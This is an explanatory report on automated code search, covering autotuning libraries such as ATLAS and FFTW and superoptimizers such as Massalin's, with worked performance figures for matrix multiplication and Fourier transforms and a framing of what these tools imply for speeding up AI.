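# Autotuning and superoptimization: what narrow code search did for computing and for AI

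## What is automated code search, and why does it make programs faster?

Automated code search uses one program to generate many versions of another, compare them, and keep a correct version that is faster or smaller. Engineers have used it since the 1980s, mostly on kernels, the small routines in which a larger program spends much of its time. It has two main branches. Autotuning picks settings from a fixed set of options, such as the size of the blocks in which a routine processes data. Superoptimization rewrites the computation itself, usually instruction by instruction, to find a faster or shorter way to compute the same function. Well-known examples are ATLAS and FFTW, numerical libraries that adapt to the computer they run on; STOKE, a superoptimizer; and AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system whose sorting routines entered a widely used C++ library. AI depends heavily on a few such kernels,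 so the history of these tools bears on how far a program with no general intelligence can speed up AI.

### One multiplication at many speeds

Matrix multiplication shows how much room there is for such a search. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. To get one entry of the result, a program multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the products. Computing the whole result takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions.

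Four lines of Python did the calculation in about seven hours. The same loops in C ran 47 times faster, because a Python interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time it runs, whereas a compiler translates C to machine code once, in advance. Spreading the loops over the processor's cores sped the program up by a further factor of about 7, rearranging the work to suit the memory system by about 20, and using instructions that handle several numbers at once by about 9. The last version carried out the same arithmetic as the first in 0.41 seconds, 62,806 times faster.

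This example is extreme, and Leiserson (2018) warned students in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for an MIT course, that they would not generally see gains of this size. Few people would multiply large matrices with hand-written Python loops, since they can call a library. In the lecture's timings, which differ somewhat from the later published ones, Intel's professionally tuned library took 0.41 seconds and the best hand-tuned version took 0.39. So the speedup of tens of thousands of times is mostly what users gain by calling a library instead of writing the loops in Python. Somebody still has to write the library, and code search took over part of that work.

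### Where the time goes

A processor carries out instructions, each a tiny step such as "add these two numbers". It can only do arithmetic on numbers in its registers, a handful of storage slots inside the processor. It has to load any other numbers from memory, which has layers. On the server in Leiserson's lecture, the nearest layer of cache (small, fast memory for copies of recently used data) holds 32 kilobytes and takes 2 nanoseconds to access. The next holds 256 kilobytes and takes 4 nanoseconds, and the last holds 25 megabytes and takes 12. Main memory holds 60 gigabytes and takes 50. One of the matrices takes up about 134 megabytes, so it doesn't fit in any of the caches.

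This is why the order of the steps matters so much. The C program has three nested loops: *i* runs over the rows of the result, *j* over its columns, and *k* over the products that make up one entry. The loops give a correct answer in any of their six possible orders. Leiserson timed all six and used a simulator to estimate how often the data each one needed was missing from cache.

| Loop order, outermost first | Running time (seconds) | Last-level cache misses |
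|---|---|---|
| i, j, k | 1,155.77 | 7.7% |
| i, k, j | 177.68 | 1.0% |
| j, i, k | 1,080.61 | 8.6% |
| j, k, i | 3,056.63 | 15.4% |
| k, i, j | 179.21 | 1.0% |
| k, j, i | 3,032.82 | 15.4% |

The slowest order takes 17 times as long as the fastest. The computer stores each matrix row after row and moves data in lines of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. When the innermost loop runs over *j*, the program reads along rows and uses all eight numbers in each line it fetches. An innermost loop over *i* reads down columns, where consecutive numbers are 32 kilobytes apart, so the processor fetches eight numbers to use one.

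Working in blocks, or tiles, helps for a related reason. To compute one full row of the result, which is 4,096 numbers, the program touches 16,785,408 places in memory because it needs the whole second matrix. A 64-by-64 tile also contains 4,096 numbers, but it needs only 64 rows of one matrix and 64 columns of the other, so the program does the same amount of arithmetic while touching 528,384 places, about a thirtieth as many.

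Vector instructions and branches also come up throughout the history of code search. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. When Leiserson allowed the compiler to use the newest ones on the server and to be less strict about rounding, the running time of an already fast version fell from 1.30 to 0.70 seconds. Branches are instructions that use the result of a test to select which code runs next. A modern processor predicts the result and carries on before the test is complete. If the prediction is wrong, it must discard that work and start again from the branch. Wrong predictions are common in sorting, where the outcome of a comparison is often nearly random, so branchless code, which has no conditional jumps, can be faster even if it contains more instructions.

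### Why compilers leave speed behind

Most programmers never deal with any of this, because the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, also improves the code where it can. It uses rules of thumb because some of the underlying problems have no general solution, and others would take far too long to solve exactly when programmers expect results in seconds. It also often lacks information about which machine the program will run on. Clang, the compiler in the lecture, avoids new vector instructions by default because many machines lack them.

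Rules of thumb are right often enough to be useful. One is to divide the outermost loop among the cores and leave the inner loops undivided. In Leiserson's test, this took 3.18 seconds, while dividing the innermost loop took 531.71 seconds, about ten times as long as using a single core. But the rules are sometimes wrong. Clang's third level of optimization is supposed to optimize more than its second, but the single-core program took 55.58 seconds at the third level and 54.63 at the second.

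Tile size is harder still to settle by rule. Leiserson tried six:

| Tile size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (seconds) | 6.74 | 2.76 | 2.49 | 1.74 | 2.33 | 2.13 |

The best value is 32, and 128 beats 64. That would be hard to derive from the cache sizes, and the lecture's advice for finding the right value is to "Experiment!" The best value may differ on another computer. Gu's *I/O (Cache) Efficiency* adapts the same lecture for a machine whose last-level cache holds 30 megabytes and has a latency of 6 nanoseconds, half that of the MIT server's.

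Human experts can do this experimenting, and they did it for decades. According to Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code*, the result can be ten or more times faster than straightforward code, even when that code already keeps the number of arithmetic operations to a minimum. But the faster code fits only one machine, and few people can read it. On other hardware, *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) reports that tiling and parallel loops raised the speed from 0.22 to 12.7 billion operations per second, almost half of the machine's theoretical maximum. It also found that each step towards that maximum made the program more specialized and harder to maintain or move to another machine. If experts must repeat this work for every new processor, there is a strong case for automating it.

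### The three parts of a code search

Leiserson summed up the manual method as "Think, code, run, run, run". A code search automates the running and some of the coding. Every such system has a search space, a test and a strategy.

The search space is the set of candidate programs that the search may consider. The six loop orders, six tile sizes and four levels of compiler optimization above make 144 candidates. Adding a second tile size, for the second layer of cache, raises that to 864, and a third raises it to 5,184. The best value for one tile size may depend on another, so, as Leiserson pointed out, the search can't settle a single number by repeatedly halving its range. Whoever defines the space also limits the result, because the search cannot return a program outside it.

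The test has to establish that a candidate is correct and how fast it is. Correctness is often easy to establish in autotuning, because a person has already checked that every option preserves the meaning of the program. However, computers round fractional numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and the designer must decide whether that counts as the same answer. Nearly all arbitrary instruction sequences compute the wrong thing, so a search over them needs equivalence checking, which means establishing that two programs give the same output on every permitted input. Trying every input is impractical for a routine that takes two 64-bit numbers, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. A few test inputs will expose most wrong candidates, but passing them does not prove that a candidate is correct.

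The obvious way to measure a candidate's speed is to run it on the target machine and time it. This captures everything the hardware does, including effects nobody understands, but it is slow and the timings vary from run to run. The alternative is a cost model, a formula or trained predictor that estimates the running time without running the candidate. A search can then consider far more candidates, but it may pick one that is slower than predicted.

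The strategy determines which candidate to try next. With 144 candidates, a search can try them all. In larger spaces, it might make random changes and mostly keep those that help, as STOKE does, or learn from rewards which moves tend to work, as AlphaDev does. A better strategy finds a good program sooner, but it doesn't change which programs are in the space or which of them are correct.

### Two kinds of search space

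Autotuning and superoptimization differ in the first of these parts. Suppose a program has to set a register to zero. The obvious instruction copies the constant 0 into it, but the program could also subtract the register from itself or combine it with itself by "exclusive or", an operation that gives 0 wherever two bits agree. On Intel's processors, the exclusive-or instruction is shorter than the copy and probably faster. A superoptimizer will find it because its search space contains every short sequence of the instructions it knows, while an autotuner that chooses among tile sizes and loop orders will not.

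That freedom can leave too many programs to check. If there are 100 possible instructions at each position (a modest figure, counting the choice of registers), there are 10²⁰ sequences of length ten, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years. Superoptimizers therefore work mostly on short stretches of code or check only a sample of the possible sequences. Autotuners can handle whole routines because a person has already ruled out almost everything that would not work. Some superoptimizers search over graphs of larger operations, such as the layers of a neural network, but they too look for a different computation with the same result.

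### Narrow systems and spillover

These systems are all narrow because each can only search one kind of object against a fixed score. A tile-size tuner takes a list of tile sizes and returns the one that makes the program run fastest. It has no model of its users and no goal beyond the score. To use it for sorting, a person would have to write a new search space and a new test.

The search is narrow, but the code it produces can be very widely useful. Davis (2025), in *High Performance Matrix Multiplication*, lists deep learning, scientific simulation and video graphics among the technologies that depend on matrix multiplication, and notes that languages like Python hand the operation to low-level libraries built around BLAS, the standard interface for basic linear algebra. A faster matrix routine written for physics can therefore end up being used to train a neural network. This report uses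 "spillover" to mean a benefit to AI development from an improvement made for another purpose. A kernel that engineers tuned for neural networks doesn't count, however much it helps, and neither does a faster sorting routine that AI developers never run.

### How much a faster routine is worth

A kernel that runs twice as fast seldom makes the whole program run twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives the exact relation. In the form that Krupke, in *Performance Engineering in Practice*, uses for teaching, if a routine accounts for a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, then

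$$\text{speedup of the whole} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

The denominator is the new running time as a share of the old. It adds the untouched part, 1 − *p*, to the improved part, which has shrunk to *p*/*s*. If a routine takes up 10% of a job's running time, doubling its speed reduces the total to 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, a saving of 5%. Doubling the speed again saves only another 2.5% of the original time, and even if the routine took no time, the job would still take 90% as long as it first did. If the routine takes up 90% of the running time, the first doubling saves 45%.

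This is why matrix multiplication matters so much, and why it matters that most software is different. IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, a guest post by Leiserson, Tao Schardl and Neil Thompson, blames much of the waste in ordinary programs on stacked layers of reused code. If a program has twenty layers, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution, it runs at roughly a hundredth of the speed it could. Because the loss is spread across the layers, a search that tunes one kernel at a time would recover little of it. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues accordingly expect the gains from better software to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

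## How did ATLAS and FFTW adapt themselves to each machine?

Linear algebra and the Fourier transform were good places to start automating this work. Many scientific programs spend most of their time in these routines, and people largely agreed on what they should compute. BLAS had standardized the names and arguments of the common matrix operations, so a program that called GEMM, the general matrix multiplication, could run fast on any computer that had a fast GEMM.

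It was hard to find people who could tune the code by hand. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, estimate that hand-tuning took many months of work by people trained in both linear algebra and optimization. By the time the code was ready, the processor it was written for was usually becoming obsolete. Computer makers paid for the work where the market was large enough. Elsewhere, users had to do without tuned code. Whaley and Dongarra (1998), in *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software*, report that they had no efficient matrix multiplication for Pentium processors running Linux until they made one.

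A new compiler could also put a library out of date. When Sun's UltraSPARC processor came out, the free compiler gcc could use only 16 of the processor's 32 registers for fractional numbers, and the fastest C code used only those 16. A later gcc could use all 32, and different code became the fastest. Anyone tuning by hand would have had to rewrite the library, even though the processor had not changed.

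### PHiPAC, a program that writes the routine

Bilmes, Asanović and colleagues at Berkeley wrote a generator, a program that takes block sizes as input and prints a matrix multiplication routine in C (*Optimizing Matrix Multiply using PHiPAC*, 1997). Scripts ran the generator with many block sizes, compiled and timed each routine, and kept the fastest.

The C code PHiPAC generates looks strange because the team had studied which jobs it could leave to the compilers of the day. Compilers assigned registers reasonably well, but they were bad at detecting when two pointers never refer to the same place in memory. A compiler that can't rule out such an overlap has to reload its data after every write, so PHiPAC's code copies values into local variables first. It also unrolls loops, writing out several passes in full so that the processor spends less time counting and jumping. In the team's example,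 a small signal filter, these changes cut memory accesses from seven to two for every five arithmetic operations.

For the innermost part of the multiplication, the scripts tried every pair of block dimensions whose product did not exceed the number of registers, at every degree of unrolling up to 20. With 32 registers, that makes 2,380 candidates. The fastest code ran at around 90% of the theoretical peak on five workstations from Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Silicon Graphics. Bilmes and colleagues found that writing the generator and the scripts took less effort than tuning one version by hand for one machine.

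PHiPAC's weakness was its installation time, usually days, because it tuned each variant of the routine separately (one for each combination of transposed and untransposed matrices). It also did poorly at first on Linux Pentiums, which is why Whaley and Dongarra began ATLAS. They reduced the amount of code that needed tuning. ATLAS copies large matrices into square blocks of one fixed size, each stored in one piece, and then multiplies the blocks. Only the routine that multiplies two blocks has to differ from machine to machine. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, copying takes time proportional to *n*² and multiplication takes time proportional to *n*³, so copying saves time overall only above a certain size. ATLAS finds that size during installation by timing multiplication with and without copying.

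### How large should a block be?

Suppose that the nearest cache holds 32 kilobytes and that each number takes 8 bytes. The cache then has room for 4,096 numbers. Multiplying a block of matrix A by a block of matrix B and adding the product to a block of the result, C, involves three blocks. If each has side *b* and all three have to fit,

$$3b^2 \le 4096, \quad\text{so}\quad b \le 36.9$$

The largest blocks that fit have side 36, and three of them hold 3,888 numbers. Three blocks of side 37 would need room for 4,107. The MIT lecture timed six tile sizes on a machine with a nearest cache of this size, and 32 was the fastest.

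The side of the block also determines how much memory traffic blocking saves. If the matrices are too large for the cache and nothing stays there, each of the *n*³ multiplications fetches one number from A and one from B, which makes 2*n*³ fetches. With blocks, there are (*n*/*b*)³ block multiplications, and each fetches 2*b*² numbers:

$$\left(\frac{n}{b}\right)^3 \times 2b^2 = \frac{2n^3}{b}$$

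For 500-by-500 matrices, blocks of side 36 reduce the fetches from 250 million to about 7 million without changing the arithmetic. Larger blocks would reduce fetches further, as long as they still fit in the cache.

The idea that all three blocks must fit in the cache is "a common misconception", according to Whaley and colleagues. Their routine works through B one column at a time, so the cache only has to hold the block of A, two columns of B and one cache line of C. The cache discards the least recently used data, so leaving room for a second column means it discards the old column rather than part of A. If a line holds eight numbers, the condition is *b*² + 2*b* + 8 ≤ 4096, which allows a side of 62 and reduces the fetches to about 4 million. The program then has to write parts of C back to slower memory more often, but on many machines of the time this made no difference because the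 nearest cache passed on every write anyway.

Two sensible rules therefore give 36 and 62, and there are more settings to choose. Registers need blocking too. A routine that keeps a 4-by-5 tile of results in registers needs 29 registers, 20 for the results and 9 for the inputs, and does 20 multiplications for every 9 numbers it loads. With only 16 registers, the best it can do is a 3-by-3 tile, with 9 multiplications for every 6 loads, which is why the change in gcc mattered.

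The processor's pipeline also complicates the choice. A multiplication takes about three to eight cycles to produce its result, so good code does unrelated work before adding that result to a total. But waiting products occupy registers, which leaves fewer for the tile. Unrolling reduces loop overhead until the code outgrows the instruction cache. Whaley and colleagues thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict the best combination of these settings, so ATLAS timed different combinations.

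### The installation search

ATLAS starts by measuring the hardware. It finds the size of the nearest cache by making a fixed number of memory accesses over a smaller and smaller area and looking for the largest jump in speed. It checks only powers of two, so it would probably report a 48-kilobyte cache as 32 kilobytes. It then runs short sequences of arithmetic to find out whether the processor can multiply and add in one instruction, how long its pipeline is, and how many registers a program can use before it slows down.

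These measurements rule out much of the search space. ATLAS then picks a nearly square register tile and times the block sizes that suit the cache. With the best block size, it times every register tile that fits. With the best tile, it times all the block sizes again, along with different settings for the pipeline and for unrolling the innermost loop. Changing a few settings at a time can miss settings that work well only in combination, but the search takes one to two hours for each number format, whereas PHiPAC's took days.

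The result also depends on how the program times the code. On a DEC AlphaStation, Whaley and Dongarra measured 147.5 million operations per second when multiplying 60-by-60 matrices read from main memory. When they repeated the multiplication five times and took the best run, so that the data was already in cache, they got 442.6 million. Few users call the routine with their data already in cache, so a search that timed code this way could pick code that is slower in practice.

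Tuning GEMM, the matrix multiplication routine, also helps with other routines. BLAS has several more operations on pairs of matrices, such as multiplying by a triangular matrix. ATLAS splits each of these in half repeatedly until most of the work is ordinary multiplication, which it passes to GEMM.

On seven machines, Whaley and Dongarra compared ATLAS's GEMM with the maker's library and with the standard Fortran version, which nobody had tuned for speed. These are their results for 500-by-500 matrices, in millions of operations per second:

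| Machine | Plain Fortran | ATLAS | Maker's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC AlphaStation 600 | 85.5 | 315.1 | 289.4 |
| HP PA8000 | 38.7 | 594.8 | 543.1 |
| IBM Power2 | 153.4 | 446.4 | 471.7 |
| Pentium Pro | 18.3 | 146.2 | 145.4 |
| Pentium II | 21.6 | 206.6 | 186.6 |
| SGI R5000 | 14.2 | 106.3 | 66.4 |
| SGI R10000 (IP27) | 98.8 | 319.4 | 288.4 |

ATLAS was 3 to 15 times as fast as plain Fortran and about as fast as the experts' code. In a larger set of timings at the same matrix size, on 15 machines whose makers supplied a library, ATLAS was faster than the library on nine and slower on six, by at most 8%. A few of the wins are less impressive than they look. For example, ATLAS ran three times as fast as the library on one Hewlett-Packard workstation, but Whaley and Dongarra didn't have access to the company's best version. ATLAS mainly saved the experts' time, since a user with no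 knowledge of the processor could get this speed overnight.

The gain was smaller in whole programs, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Whaley and Dongarra timed LU factorization, a standard step in solving systems of equations. With ATLAS, it ran about three times as fast on the Pentium II as with plain Fortran, compared with nearly ten times for GEMM alone. Intel's library was slower than ATLAS at GEMM but faster at LU factorization. One likely reason is that ATLAS did not yet cover the BLAS routines for vectors, so the test used plain Fortran for those.

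Tuning those routines would have gained less anyway. Multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each matrix entry only once, so keeping the entries in cache doesn't help. Whaley and colleagues estimated typical gains of 10 to 300% for such operations and 0 to 15% for operations on vectors alone.

ATLAS also depended on the C compiler. On Intel's i860 it reached no more than 12 million operations per second, while Intel's own routine exceeded 40 million. When ATLAS's developers rewrote the block routine in Fortran, it came close to Intel's speed, so they blamed the slowness on the C compiler, and no choice of block size could have fixed that.

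### Splitting a Fourier transform

A discrete Fourier transform turns a list of *n* numbers, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

$$Y_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} X_j\,\omega^{jk}, \qquad \omega = e^{-2\pi i/n}$$

Computing a discrete Fourier transform of size *n* directly takes *n*² multiplications, because each of the *n* outputs is a sum of *n* terms. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, gets the same answer with far fewer. Its most common form, the Cooley–Tukey algorithm, splits a transform of size *n* = *n*₁*n*₂ into smaller ones. The program does *n*₂ transforms of size *n*₁, multiplies the results by constants called twiddle factors, and then does *n*₁ transforms of size *n*₂. For *n* = 128, the direct method takes 16,384 multiplications. Splitting 128 into 4 × 32 gives four transforms of size 32 (4,096 multiplications),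 128 twiddle factors (one multiplication each) and 32 transforms of size 4 (512 multiplications), for a total of 4,736. The program can split the transforms of size 32 again.

Textbook FFT programs usually halve the transform's size repeatedly until it reaches 1. FFTW, a free library by Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson, chooses the factors it divides the size by to suit the machine. Johnson and Frigo (2008) found in *Implementing FFTs in Practice* that FFTW was 5 to 40 times as fast as a textbook routine on a 3-gigahertz Intel processor, with the largest advantage on long transforms.

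Little of that comes from doing less arithmetic, since even the best method known when they wrote needs only about 25% fewer operations than the 1965 version. Memory matters more, because the usual textbook program goes through the entire list once for each halving and fetches it from main memory each time. A list of about a million numbers takes 20 passes. If the program instead finishes one half before it starts the other, it soon reaches pieces that fit in the cache and can be halved further without more fetches. A 32-kilobyte cache holds 2,048 complex numbers of 16 bytes each, which eliminates roughly ten of the 20 passes. This works for a cache of any size, and the program doesn't need to measure it. Splitting by larger factors, such as 32, saves still more.

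### Codelets and genfft

FFTW stops splitting when a piece is small, usually 64 numbers or fewer, and passes it to a codelet, a block of loop-free C code that computes a transform of one fixed size. The codelet for size 64 has 912 additions and 248 multiplications in about 2,400 lines. Frigo (1999), in *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler*, doubted that any programmer could easily write this codelet by hand.

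A program called genfft writes FFTW's codelets. Given a size, it builds a graph of the calculation from standard formulas, simplifies the graph by algebra, orders the steps to keep intermediate results in registers, and outputs C code. Genfft produced about 95% of FFTW's code. On Digital's Alpha processor, the codelet for size 64 was about twice as fast as Digital's own library.

Some of the simplifications were new. A published algorithm for transforms of size 13 used 214 additions and 76 multiplications. From the same algorithm, genfft produced code with 176 additions and 68 multiplications, because its rules removed operations that the published version had kept. Another rule makes every constant positive, changing additions to subtractions where necessary. This saves no arithmetic, but it made the code 10 to 15% faster because C compilers of the time loaded a number and its negative separately.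 genfft itself applies fixed rules and does no search. Frigo arrived at some of these rules, including the one for ordering the steps, by trial and error.

### The planner

FFTW searches when it combines the codelets. Before the first transform of a given size, the user's program calls FFTW's planner, which times different ways of splitting that size and returns the fastest as a plan. The program can then reuse the plan. ATLAS searches once per installation, whereas FFTW searches for each kind of transform a program needs.

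Frigo and Johnson's *FFTW* describes a possible plan for a transform of size 128, which splits off a factor of 4, splits the remaining 32 by a factor of 8, and solves the remaining size 4 directly. FFTW carries out this plan by running the size-4 codelet on 32 groups of four numbers, combining the results with 16 runs of a size-8 codelet that includes the twiddle factors, and finishing with 32 runs of a similar size-4 codelet.

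To evaluate a first factor of 4, the planner needs a good plan for size 32. It finds one the same way, by timing the size-32 codelet against the various ways of splitting 32, and saves the fastest. If it later tries a first factor of 2, which leaves 64, it can reuse the saved plan for 32 when it tries splitting 64 into 2 × 32. Reusing saved solutions to smaller problems in this way is called dynamic programming.

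FFTW's planner saves a lot of time by assuming that the best plan for a given size, such as 32, is also best inside a larger transform. If a plan is a sequence of factors, each a power of two up to 64, there are 63 plans for size 128, but the planner has to time only 27 candidates across all the sizes involved. For size 32,768, it times 75 candidates instead of 15,109 plans. The assumption is not strictly true, because the larger transform leaves different data in the cache, but Frigo and Johnson tried planning with and without it and found that it gave good results.

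Among many FFTW plans for a transform of size 32,768, operation counts differed by less than 4%, but speeds differed widely, and the plan with the fewest operations was not the fastest. The best plan also changed with the machine. For size 1,024, it was 8 × 8 × 16 on an UltraSPARC and 32 × 32 on an Alpha.

The third version of FFTW gave the planner more choices, including the order of loops and whether to copy data before working on it. In *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3*, Frigo and Johnson report that for a transform of size 65,536, the planner chose 32 × 8 × 16 × 16 on a Pentium 4 and 4 × 32 × 16 × 32, with extra copying, on a PowerPC G5. The copying surprised them because it looks like wasted work, but it often raised the speed by 20% or more. They wrote that they could find explanations for such plans afterwards but couldn't predict them.

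FFTW users can choose how long planning takes. In patient mode, the planner tries nearly everything in its search space. Impatient mode leaves out some options and often takes a tenth of the time. Estimate mode uses a simple cost model instead of timing plans. The model counts arithmetic operations and unnecessary memory accesses. On the G5, impatient plans for one-dimensional transforms were at most 11% slower than patient ones, but one two-dimensional transform was 47% slower. Estimated plans were typically 20% slower and at worst 72% slower. Johnson and Frigo later wrote that estimated plans were two to three times slower for some large transforms.

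A plan chosen on one machine can also be slow on another. When Frigo and Johnson ran the G5's plans on the Pentium 4 and vice versa, at least a third of the transform sizes lost 20% or more of their speed, and the worst lost 40%. The codelets were the same, so this is good evidence that adapting the plan to the machine was worthwhile.

In tests of more than 50 programs, FFTW with patient plans was generally faster than the other freely available ones and comparable to the hardware makers' libraries. The margin varied with transform size. On an IBM workstation, the first version of FFTW was 55% faster than IBM's library for size 64, 12% slower for size 16,384 and 7% faster for size 131,072.

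### Was the search necessary?

ATLAS showed that timing thousands of candidates works, but not whether a method that took less computation would also work. In 2005, Yotov, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?* by replacing ATLAS's search with formulas that computed block sizes, register tiles and the other settings from cache sizes, the number of registers and the delays of the arithmetic units. They kept everything else the same, including the generator, so any difference in speed had to come from the settings.

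Yotov's team wanted to know why ordinary compilers did so much worse than ATLAS. They read ATLAS's generator and found only standard techniques, not a trick that compiler researchers had missed. They also tested whether formulas are too crude for modern hardware, using a version that chose its settings by formula instead of searching through candidate programs. On all ten of their platforms, the formulas gave settings close to the best, and the code ran about as fast as the code found by search. This suggests that formulas can work well on modern hardware, at least for matrix multiplication. Their version still needed some timing, because it ran small tests to measure the hardware.

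Gunnels, Henry and van de Geijn (2001) had already used a mathematical analysis of the memory layers to build fast matrix multiplication routines. They pointed out that the same results could narrow a self-tuning library's search. The library can use the analysis to discard most candidates, then time the rest to choose among them.

Both versions in Yotov's experiment also shared ATLAS's limits. On the Pentium 4, ATLAS's generated code ran at about 1.5 billion operations per second, because neither the generator nor the C compilers used the processor's new vector instructions. The full ATLAS package more than doubled that, to 3.3 billion, because experts had added hand-written routines to the search space. The installer timed these too and used one if it was fastest.

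Kazushige Goto, then at the University of Texas at Austin, went further than ATLAS by hand. *Writing the Fastest Code, by Hand, for Fun* (Markoff, 2005), a *New York Times* profile, called him a human computer in its headline. He wrote the inner routines in assembly language, the text form of machine instructions, and designed them around larger blocks. ATLAS used blocks that fit in the nearest cache, but Goto saw that a processor could often fetch numbers from the second cache fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Half of a 256-kilobyte cache holds a block of side 128, about twice the side that fits in the nearest cache, and traffic from main memory falls accordingly. Goto also arranged the data so that the processor spent less time looking up memory addresses. ATLAS could not have found this design by timing more candidates, because its generator could not produce it.

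BLIS, a later framework from the same university, made Goto's design easier to move between machines. An expert writes one small routine for each type of processor, and portable C code handles the rest. The developers showed that formulas could supply the block sizes, with results equal or close to those experts had reached by experiment. The size of the register tile is a simple example. Intel's Haswell processors of 2013 can start two vector instructions per cycle, each of which multiplies and adds four 8-byte numbers and takes five cycles to finish. To stay busy, the processor needs 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 separate sums in progress. BLIS uses a 6-by-8 tile, which holds 48 sums in 12 of the 16 vector registers.

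For matrix multiplication, formulas could replace search once people understood the problem well enough. That took years, and ATLAS was useful in the meantime. Somebody also has to derive the formulas, and BLIS still needs a hand-written routine for each processor. The case for search is stronger for Fourier transforms, where the best split varies from size to size in ways that nobody had managed to predict. The simple cost model in FFTW's estimate mode lost a good deal of speed. Later systems, including Halide's, trained a model on measured timings instead of deriving one by hand.

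### What people use now

Few people who multiply matrices today depend on ATLAS, whose last stable release came out in 2016. The most common free library is OpenBLAS, which continues Goto's code and uses hand-tuned routines for each family of processors. The ready-made Linux and Windows versions of NumPy, the standard numerical package for Python, include OpenBLAS. AMD bases its library on BLIS, Intel and Apple supply their own, and Nvidia supplies one for its graphics processors. Neural network software also calls many of these libraries.

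FFTW has lasted better than ATLAS. MATLAB, a widely used package for numerical work, uses it for Fourier transforms, and programs written for FFTW can switch to Intel's or Nvidia's FFT libraries with little change. But many users of Fourier transforms also do without a timed search. NumPy uses PocketFFT, a smaller library that factors the transform length by fixed rules, so users don't have to wait for planning.

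## How do superoptimizers find better instruction sequences?

A superoptimizer builds programs from individual processor instructions, whereas ATLAS and FFTW combine pieces of code supplied by a person or a generator. This lets a superoptimizer find methods that nobody gave it. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) introduced the idea and the name. Massalin's program tried every sequence of one instruction, then two, and so on, until a sequence did the same job as the original code. The first match is the shortest program that can be built from the instructions included in the search.

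### A program of four instructions

One of Massalin's examples is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The obvious implementation uses comparisons and conditional jumps. A C compiler for the Motorola 68020 processor produced nine instructions, and Massalin thought clever programmers could manage with six, but the superoptimizer found a version with four.

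The four instructions use two registers, called A and B here, and the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed its register. The input *x* starts in A, and the answer ends up in B.

| Step | *x* = −5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 14, carry 0 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = −1, carry 1 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 |
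| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = 9, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −14, carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = −1 | B = 0 | B = 1 |

Doubling the number pushes its sign bit into the carry flag. The second step uses that bit to set B to −1 or 0, whatever B held before. The third step matters only for its effect on the flag, which ends up as 1 unless *x* was zero. The last step combines the value in B with the flag. The program has no branches, and neither do many of the others Massalin found, including one that finds the larger of two numbers.

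The search depended on a fast way to reject wrong programs. Massalin's first version compared programs exactly, by working out each output as a logical formula of the input bits. It tested about 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs and compared its answers with the correct ones, which raised the rate to 50,000 a second. For signum, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which rule out any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input unchanged. The search then tested every number from −1024 to 1024. A program could pass these tests and still be wrong on other inputs, so Massalin checked the survivors by hand, and had yet to find an incorrect one.

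### How quickly the candidates multiply

If there are *b* possible instructions at each position, there are *b*ᵏ sequences of length *k*. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, estimated *b* at between 100 and 1,000 for their own superoptimizer, depending on the processor and the stage of the search. At Massalin's 50,000 programs a second, an exhaustive search would take this long:

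| Length | Candidates if *b* = 100 | Time | Candidates if *b* = 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 0.2 seconds | 1 million | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 20 seconds | 1 billion | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 100 million | 33 minutes | 1 trillion | 231 days |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.3 days | 10¹⁵ | 634 years |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 231 days | 10¹⁸ | 634,000 years |

When *b* is 1,000, a computer a thousand times faster can search sequences only one instruction longer in the same time. The manual for Aha!, a later program of the same type, accordingly gives four instructions as the practical limit on most machines (Warren (2008), in *A Hacker's Assistant*).

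Massalin's search reached sequences of 12 instructions in several hours, but only by using just 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. Trying every 12-instruction sequence with even ten kinds would have taken 231 days, so most of the time saved must have come from pruning. The program skipped any sequence containing a part that a shorter sequence could replace, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X.

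But restricting the instructions weakens the guarantee. Massalin's shortest program for multiplying by 625 had seven instructions. Granlund and Kenner pointed out that the 68020's instruction for computing memory addresses can also multiply by 5. Using it four times multiplies by 625, and the program needs only two copies between registers, for a total of six instructions. Their own search left out almost all constants. Allowing every 32-bit constant would have raised *b* above four billion.

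### Proofs and stored rewrites

Denali, which Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall published in 2002, generates only programs that do the same thing as the original. It derives them by applying rules that preserve the program's meaning, such as the rule that doubling a number is the same as adding it to itself. A theorem prover then looks for the best of these programs. This allows for longer programs and more kinds of instruction, but an expert has to write the rules, and Denali can't find an improvement that depends on a missing rule.

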